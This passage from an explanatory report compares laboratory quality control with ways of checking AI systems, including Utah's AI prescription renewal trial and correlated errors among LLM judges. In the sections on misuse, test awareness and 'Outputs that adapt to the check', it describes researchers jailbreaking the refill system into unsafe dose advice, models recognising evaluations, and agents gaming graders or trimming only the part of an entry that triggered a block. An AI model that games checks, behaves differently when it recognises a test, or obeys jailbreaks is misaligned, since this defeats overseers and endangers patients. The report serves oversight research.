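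Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged that fixed checks could enforce 34 of 57 safety requirements for an agent working with medical records. Language models had drafted the requirements, so the proportion is only a rough guide. The requirements that fixed checks could not enforce included bans on unsupported information, which a model might partly enforce.

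Where both kinds of check apply, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends letting a rule's rejection override a model's approval, but never the reverse. The radiology and network systems both work this way. The model's blocks should normally go back to the agent first, because so many of them are wrong.

The radiology, network and plan-length studies did not test human reviewers, so they support a role for people only indirectly. A person can get information that neither kind of check has, by calling the other hospital or looking at the scan. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and asking a person to confirm before the agent closes a task. In their study, 55% of serious errors occurred when the agent reported that it had finished. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that write up medical consultations,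 gives doctors similar advice on what to check before signing. All three products had recorded planned steps as done, including a heart tracing that nobody had yet booked.

With both checks in place, 13.2% of attempts still had a serious error. If a reviewer fixed half of those, confirming every task would be worthwhile under the cost rule for reviews once a serious error cost more than about 15 reviews. Real records probably contain fewer traps than these cases did, so serious errors would probably be rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold would rise to 200 reviews. Delayed treatment for a clot in the lung could easily cost that much, but a wrong date for a routine scan might not.

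## Utah's prescription renewal trial and who answers for an automatic decision

An AI system in Utah has helped to renew prescriptions for real patients since January 2026, whereas the Berlin agents handled fictional ones. The company Doctronic runs the service under an agreement with the state, which can suspend some rules so that companies can test new technology. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctors check every renewal at first, but the plan is for them to check only a sample eventually.

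### What the software can renew

Suppose a man is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how software can renew his prescription. He proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The software checks that the name matches, then looks up his latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. He answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests he should have had. If his answers fit the software's guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

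The software passes the request to a doctor if:

- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the man's answers conflict, or his case is complex or falls outside the guidelines
- his condition suggests that the drug may be causing a problem
- he or the pharmacist asks for a doctor

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

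The last of these exclusions doesn't match the list. Nonalgorithmic points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum says that kidney function matters for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. This weakens the office's case against requiring access to each patient's full medical record, which was that the record would add little because the list already excluded the drugs for which it mattered most. Yet the memorandum also proposes requiring Doctronic to have current laboratory values before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots.

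That proposal resembles the laboratory rule that holds a result when the patient's age or sex is missing. A renewal service could hold a metformin renewal whenever it has no recent kidney test result for the patient. Asking the patient is a weaker check because many people don't know their results.

### How many cases doctors review first

The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
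2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

However, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug classes before it leaves phase one, and Nonalgorithmic also describes the reviews as applying to each group of medicines. The state presumably tightened the requirement after signing, from 250 reviews to at least 2,250.

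Progress has been slow. After seven months the trial was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nonalgorithmic cites company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If a class needs 250 completed renewals, at most two of the nine could have reached that number by the end of September, so most of the trial is probably still in phase one in December 2026. The agreement's first twelve months ended in late October, and it allows one extension of up to a year. The state has presumably granted the extension, because Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November.

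Phase one resembles the part of a laboratory's launch test in which people and software check the same real results. Laboratories usually compare many more cases, though. The Chinese standard, for example, specifies three months or 50,000 reports. Utah's agreement also doesn't restart the count after an error, whereas KingMed's software does.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Utah later set targets for another company, Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first target allows at most four disagreements. It is a fairly loose test, because a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time.

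### What 250 reviews can show

If doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the statistical rule of three. Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to detect a system that often makes mistakes, but it is a poor test for rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, there is only a 22% chance that a set of 250 would include one.

Counting by class makes the test stronger, since a system that handles allergy tablets well may handle blood thinners badly. But with 192 drugs in nine classes, 250 requests per class come to about a dozen per drug, and popular drugs will take most of them. A rarely used drug could reach phase two with no reviewed cases. The state's proposal to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and add questions for blood thinners makes sense because it deals with dangers doctors already know about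 without waiting for them to appear in such a small sample.

The later samples may also be too small. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is under 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most six or seven a month. If 1% of renewals were wrong, reviewers would find at most one error every 15 months, on average. Doctors could easily keep reviewing every renewal at that volume, and sampling would make sense only after the service had grown a great deal.

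### What the doctors found

The state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought that 31% of the cases passed to them didn't need a doctor. For every 100 requests, that gives:

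| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more, or agreed with the hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 8.7 | 19.3 |

If we treat the doctors' decisions as correct, the AI held about 75% of the requests that needed a doctor and let through 88% of those that didn't. Of the requests it held, 69% needed a doctor. This positive predictive value is far higher than that of most laboratory rules, partly because about a quarter of all these requests needed a doctor.

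Doctronic prefers a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which either the first doctor approved the renewal or a second doctor did after the first objected. By that standard, the AI held about 90% of the cases that needed a doctor. But second doctors saw only disputed renewals, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair comparison would also have sent them some of the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

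Both doctors objected to the remaining 3%. If each doctor had objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would have objected to only 0.8%, so many of these cases were probably real problems. By September, both doctors had objected in 13 cases, according to Nonalgorithmic. If those were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they made up more than 2%. Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% target on either measure of agreement.

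Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that, before these results, the state had said the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. The number probably comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote and the company cited in its application. In that study, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Those patients had new complaints, so the study didn't test whether the AI could tell when a long-standing prescription had become unsuitable.

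Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. But in phase one, doctors can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives it, so the absence of harm mostly reflects the AI and the doctors working together and can't show what would happen without the doctors.

Agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors also doesn't show that the patient's information was complete, because the doctors judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the doctor may both approve the drug, and this will count as a success in the statistics. Similarly, rerunning a mislabelled blood sample doesn't show that it came from the wrong patient. To find such errors, the state could compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records or later hospital admissions.

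### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical assessment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

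The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It refused to suspend the trial on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and offered to share the data with the board. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases.

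The American College of Physicians (2026), commenting on the later phases, wrote that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use independently, and opposed automatic renewal until there is independently validated evidence. It also warned that doctors may trust the AI's recommendations too much. Reviewers in phase one could then approve renewals they would have questioned on their own, which would raise the agreement rate without making the system any safer. The state could measure this by adding fictional requests with known dangers, as Anthropic did with planted commands.

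The best argument for the trial is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its memorandum that covering clinicians commonly approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. It adds that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that going without medication also harms people. These are good reasons to compare the AI with ordinary practice rather than perfect care. But the office concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either.

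There is little evidence yet on the benefits. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the state had only anecdotes, such as praise for round-the-clock service, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

Deliberate misuse is a separate concern. Axios reports that security researchers got the system behind the refill service to triple a patient's dose of pain medication and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. The state replied that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the release of controlled substances. Fixed limits, such as a block on controlled substances, are a sensible defence because they apply whatever someone gets the model to write.

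Doctronic may also change how the system decides. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had held unnecessarily. That would save doctors' time, but it could also let more unsuitable renewals through, as happened with laboratory results when Zhongshan Hospital loosened its rules. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to repeat the 250 reviews after such a change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned that companies may significantly alter a system already in use without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget.

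Utah is expanding its programme. In October it authorised AI to write first-time acne prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests accepted and refused, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints, and any harm it learns of. Harm could easily go unreported, because a patient who falls ill after a bad renewal may go to a hospital that never finds out who renewed the drug.

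The agreement makes the company responsible for operating and monitoring its system, and it preserves patients' right to sue. A prescription must name a prescriber, but under the agreement the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being named, provided the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. An automatic renewal may therefore carry the name of a doctor who played no part in the decision and won't have to answer for it to the licensing authority.

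Patients may also struggle to hold the company to account. In May, the state found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the trial's improvements. Yet Nonalgorithmic, summarising an August article in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that the terms still cap damages and require individual arbitration. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases, mostly because the question has not been brought before them.

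### How laboratories assign responsibility

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), an American laboratory that tests patients' samples needs a certificate, and all but the simplest must have a director with set qualifications. The director can delegate tasks but remains responsible for making sure that staff do them properly. The director is also responsible when software releases a wrong potassium result that nobody reviewed.

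The College of American Pathologists, which inspects and accredits laboratories, requires them to test their autoverification process before use, at least once a year afterwards, and whenever a change could affect the autoverification rules (checklist item GEN.43875). Under a similar requirement, Doctronic would have to retest its system each time the company tuned it.

CLIA also requires outside proficiency testing. For most regulated tests, an approved organisation sends the laboratory five samples three times a year. The laboratory doesn't know the right answers and must test the samples as it would its patients' samples. It usually has to get four of the five right, and repeated failure can stop it from offering the test. An outside body could test a renewal service in a similar way, by submitting requests for fictional patients whose drugs have become unsafe.

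Five samples can detect only serious problems. A laboratory that got 10% of samples wrong would still pass a round of five about 92% of the time. Fictional patients cost less to produce than blood samples, so the organiser could test an AI system on hundreds of them. The organiser would need to keep them secret and change them often, or a company could adjust its system to pass.

In 2024, Herman, Reece and Weissman proposed overseeing medical AI on the model of clinical laboratories, but warned that the laboratory system has its own weaknesses. England's faulty HbA1c results show one of these, because comparisons among users of the same analyser hid the error they shared. Hospitals that use the same AI model could also miss a shared error if they compared their results only with one another.

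A named director would fill the clearest gap in Utah's arrangement. To be more than someone to blame, that person would need the power to stop automatic renewals, access to error data, and enough time to study it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

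Software that makes treatment decisions would usually count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for AI in such products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, a year later than those for high-risk uses such as recruitment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start to August 2028 at the latest for these products and December 2027 at the latest for the other uses. A service like Doctronic's would therefore not face these duties in Europe before August 2027.

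Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so automatic renewal with good monitoring might comply. Neither sets a maximum rate of missed errors or requires anyone to test whether overseers notice them. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, although they had the authority to refuse all of them. A deployer who wants oversight to work would have to add a test of the overseers, such as planted errors.

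## Conditions that laboratory checks rely on and AI systems may lack

Laboratories developed acceptance ranges, delta checks and quality control samples for instruments that analyze blood. These checks work because a result is a number with a known range, the patient often has an earlier result for comparison, and control material behaves in the instrument much as a patient's sample does. They also rely on each check failing independently of what it checks, the method staying the same between validations, and the sample not changing because it is being checked. Laboratories don't always meet these conditions, as England's HbA1c results showed, but AI systems fall much further short of them.

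### Wrong answers that look normal

Raymond (2026), a pathologist, argues in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* that hospitals should govern clinical AI as they govern laboratory instruments, with validation before use, daily controls and limits that trigger action. But Raymond sees no exact laboratory counterpart to the way an AI system's error can be persuasive because it is fluent and confident. When an analyser makes an error, the result is a number that staff can question or repeat.

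A wrong number can look normal too, like the potassium of 4.4 from a haemolysed sample. But a single rule can stop a potassium of 12, while no such limit exists for a paragraph. Limits may not help even when an AI system gives a number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but an answer of three would pass any sensible range check.

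Citations have a similar problem. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, report that language models invent fewer references when they can search the web. But in roughly a quarter to a half of citations, the source exists and fits the topic but doesn't support the claim. A rule that checks only whether the source exists would pass all of these citations.

Writing style gives readers little help. In *The detectability paradox* by Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026), nine doctors and trainees tried to tell model-written medical reports from human ones and were right 60% of the time. A trained classifier was right 98% of the time, but knowing whether a model or a human wrote a report doesn't show whether it is correct.

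The nearest substitute for a known range is a test that someone defines in advance. Lotz and Wenzel think AI agents save the most time where such tests exist, as they do for much computer code. They describe SPARK, a pathology research system that runs each script it writes on ten small image samples and has up to three attempts to fix errors. This test catches scripts that crash or run too slowly, but not those that run smoothly and calculate the wrong thing.

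### Asking the same question again

A delta check works because a patient's creatinine today should resemble last month's. Most AI outputs have no earlier version to compare, but a deployer can give a model the same question several times and hold the answer if the replies differ. This catches errors that vary between attempts, but fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% and other answers 10%, the wrong answer will appear more often than the right one in about 99% of 50-attempt runs.

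*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Most of the answers came from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. The table applies a routing rule to the science questions that releases the majority answer if at least 80% of 50 attempts agree and holds it otherwise. The sensitivities follow from Ding's other figures.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step |
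|---|---|---|
| Majority answers that are wrong | 52% | 42% |
| Pass rate | 77% | 59% |
| Released answers that are wrong | 48% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 29% | 61% |

For GPT-4.1, the rule is hardly better than chance, since holding 23% of answers at random would catch about 23% of the errors. It works better for the smaller model, which was less consistent. In a smaller test of newer models on 48 questions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 20% of those from the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions are much harder than most routine work, and a few may have the wrong answer listed as correct, so a deployer shouldn't expect the same error rates.

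*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.85. In five open models, a fixed preference for particular wrong answers explained nearly all the agreement on wrong answers, and more attempts can't remove such a preference. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across attempts were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

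Changing an irrelevant detail is a stronger test than repeating the question. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer on only 56% of 48 questions. Some of its apparent confidence came from an option's position in the list.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models with repeated attempts at each question and close variants of it. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four attempts in a row right 88.5% of the time. The two figures are close, which suggests that the errors on these easy tasks were scattered, and asking again in different ways can expose scattered errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning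 helped much less there than on text.

Some systems instead ask a model to review its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models applied a concept the same way when they produced an answer and when they later judged it. The more consistent models also repeated more clinical errors that doctors had confirmed. Other differences among the ten models could explain this, but it is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

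Comparing a new version of a system with the previous one has the same limitation. The differences show a deployer which outputs to review, but the comparison misses errors that both versions make.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An analyser can't process a control sample more carefully than a patient's blood, but some AI models could work more carefully on a test than in real use, because they can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test tasks and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked them to identify each as a test or real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors.

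These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers asked the models directly and chose the questions that worked best for each one. The real sessions came from public collections, which may differ from a deployer's own traffic. The study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they act differently when they do. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

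If a model can recognise planted tasks, its error rate on them could be much lower than on real tasks. Suppose a model recognises 80% of planted tasks as tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose it also makes errors on 2% of the tasks it takes for tests and 10% of the others. The deployer would measure an error rate of 3.6% on the planted tasks, while the rate on real tasks would be 8.4%.

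Looking for comments such as "this seems to be a test" won't reliably reveal whether a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. Signals inside every model separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, yet no model gave any sign of this awareness in more than 6.1% of its replies. The internal signal also barely predicted which replies those would be. When models do comment on being tested, they can be hard to evaluate. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

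One substitute is to build tests from real work. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute summarised tasks that its staff had given Claude Code and reran them in a test environment. They then asked the model which sessions looked like tests. Because the tasks were real, any signs of testing had to come from the environment, which the researchers could improve.

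A deployer can also take a real case and change one fact, so that the right response is known. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried this with chemistry results on the free version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT found three of five planted errors when asked in the ordinary way to evaluate the results, and the other two only after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. Testers who tell a model to look for errors can therefore overestimate how many it finds in routine use. Five errors are too few to estimate a rate, but Lavinda cites a much larger study in which researchers added one false detail to each of a set of clinical cases. Six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 83% of their outputs.

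Lavinda also included an unaltered case, and the model raised unfounded concerns about it. Without such cases, a deployer can't distinguish a careful checker from one that flags every case. The most realistic test would mix altered and unaltered cases into normal work, with ordinary wording and the usual tools. The deployer would have to keep the altered cases from reaching a real patient or customer, as laboratories do when they test new rules.

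### When the checker makes the same mistake

A haemolysis index can catch a bad potassium result because it measures something else, the colour of the sample. But two language models may read the same text and misunderstand it in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

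Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models used as judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, then when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is:

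*e* + *r*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.56, a second judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors and catch only about 40%, although it is right 92% of the time overall.

A weaker judge can catch more. Small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. The table estimates what happens if a deployer holds every choice on which the checker disagrees with a model that is 92% accurate:

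| Checker | Sensitivity | Correct choices held | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 92% accurate | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| Another leading model | 40% | 4% | 50% |
| Small open model | 55% | 33% | 13% |

The small model catches more errors, but it also holds a third of the correct choices for review. Neither real checker performs nearly as well as the independent one.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between judges. Their main panel of ten, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4. Independence is valuable only if the judges are also accurate enough. A mixed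 panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Using a different kind of software doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in another way. Some tasks are too hard for every current model. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception that included GPT-6 Astra, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions, so a vote among those models could not produce the right count on those questions.

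The better substitutes give the checker information that the first model didn't have, such as a database entry or the result of running code. Where only another model is available, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which errors the models share. Before relying on the second model, a deployer can then estimate how many errors it will catch.

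### Methods that change between validations

A laboratory validates an analyser for a fixed task and revalidates it when something changes, such as the batch of reagent. Lotz and Wenzel point out that an AI agent may get a different task every time someone uses it. Average performance on a set of test tasks is a poor guide to how the agent will do on a new kind of task, and they regard how to validate such agents as an open question.

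Their partial answer is to validate the agent's tools separately. An image analysis program or a database query has a fixed task, so a deployer can test it the way a laboratory tests an analyser. This does not test the agent's choice of tools and inputs. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer treatment system that links each step to a named source, so a person can check the combined steps without reconstructing all of the model's reasoning. That person would still have to read the sources, because real sources often fail to support the claims attached to them.

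Measurements can vary even when nobody changes anything. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers had another model grade the same 100 replies four times, at the setting meant to minimise random variation. The grader judged 57, 46, 49 and 52 of the replies usable, a coefficient of variation of about 9%. This is twice the analytical variation that Hong and colleagues measured for creatinine. Every verdict that changed between the first two rounds was on a borderline reply. The developers now average several rounds and don't treat differences of a few points as real, much as a laboratory allows for analytical variation when it sets a delta limit.

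Small changes to the instructions can also affect results. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of models' descriptions of alien creatures, used five rewordings of one prompt. The scores and some of the rankings changed, so its developers advise against comparing results from different wordings. A deployer who edits a prompt has in effect changed the method, even if the model is the same.

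The closest equivalent to laboratory practice is to record the exact model version and prompt, and to repeat a fixed set of tests whenever either changes. In Ding's main study, nobody had logged the exact model versions behind the 265,000 answers, and Ding could not recover them. But repeating the fixed tests won't detect a change in the work itself. Raymond warns that a model can become less accurate without any alarm as patients, coding practices or workflows change. To catch that, a deployer has to keep adding recent cases to the test set.

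### Outputs that adapt to the check

The potassium level in a blood sample doesn't depend on the laboratory's acceptance range. Laboratory staff do sometimes adapt to checks, as when some repeated controls until the values were acceptable. AI systems can also adapt, because developers often train or tune them using scores from an automatic grader. This reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the work.

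Wahi describes a system that revised its own instructions in this way. One revision copied phrasing that the grader scored highly, without improving the work. Adjusting the grader to match human judgement could similarly make it fit the examples used for the adjustment and little else. A system can also adapt its output within a single task. A radiology agent in Berlin, for example, removed only the part of an entry that had triggered a block. Outsiders may also write inputs designed to get past a check.

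Wahi recommends adding a test case that no honest analysis could solve. A system that gets every answer right, even that one, has probably had access to the answers, so after a perfect score the deployer investigates instead of launching. This takes only one extra case per test set, and it works however the answers leaked. It won't expose a system that has learned what the grader prefers, because that system would still fail the impossible case. To detect such a system, a deployer needs test cases and graders that played no part in the tuning, along with people who judge a sample of the outputs for themselves.

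### What AI deployers can do that laboratories can't

A technologist can rerun a blood sample only until it runs out, but an AI deployer can store every input and rerun it as often as necessary, through the current system or a proposed replacement. Stopping early can keep the cost of these reruns low. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the replies agreed used 60% fewer attempts than always making 50, with the same error rate. Agreement helped show when further attempts would waste money, even though it was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

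Simulation also makes rare errors easier to study. Few laboratories could plant the roughly 3,000 false samples needed to show that an error rate is below 0.1%, but software can produce thousands of altered cases from real ones. The deployer chose what to alter, so nobody has to work out each answer from scratch, but someone should check that the alterations make sense.

The number of different cases matters more than the number of runs. Ding's 265,000 answers came from only 394 questions, so they show precisely how the models handle those questions but much less about how they handle others. After running each case a few times, a deployer will usually learn more from a new case than from another repeat.

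AI systems also have the advantage of complete logs, because they can record every input, tool call, rule and decision in a form that software can search. Iowa's blood count laboratory had to separate its instrument warnings by hand. Lotz and Wenzel caution that these AI records are often too long for people to review, and that a model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. The logs are therefore more useful for finding affected cases after a fault than for catching each error as it happens. After the HbA1c error, England's hospitals had to collect new blood samples. A deployer with complete logs could run the affected inputs through a corrected system the same day, although it would still have to find out what people had done with the wrong answers.
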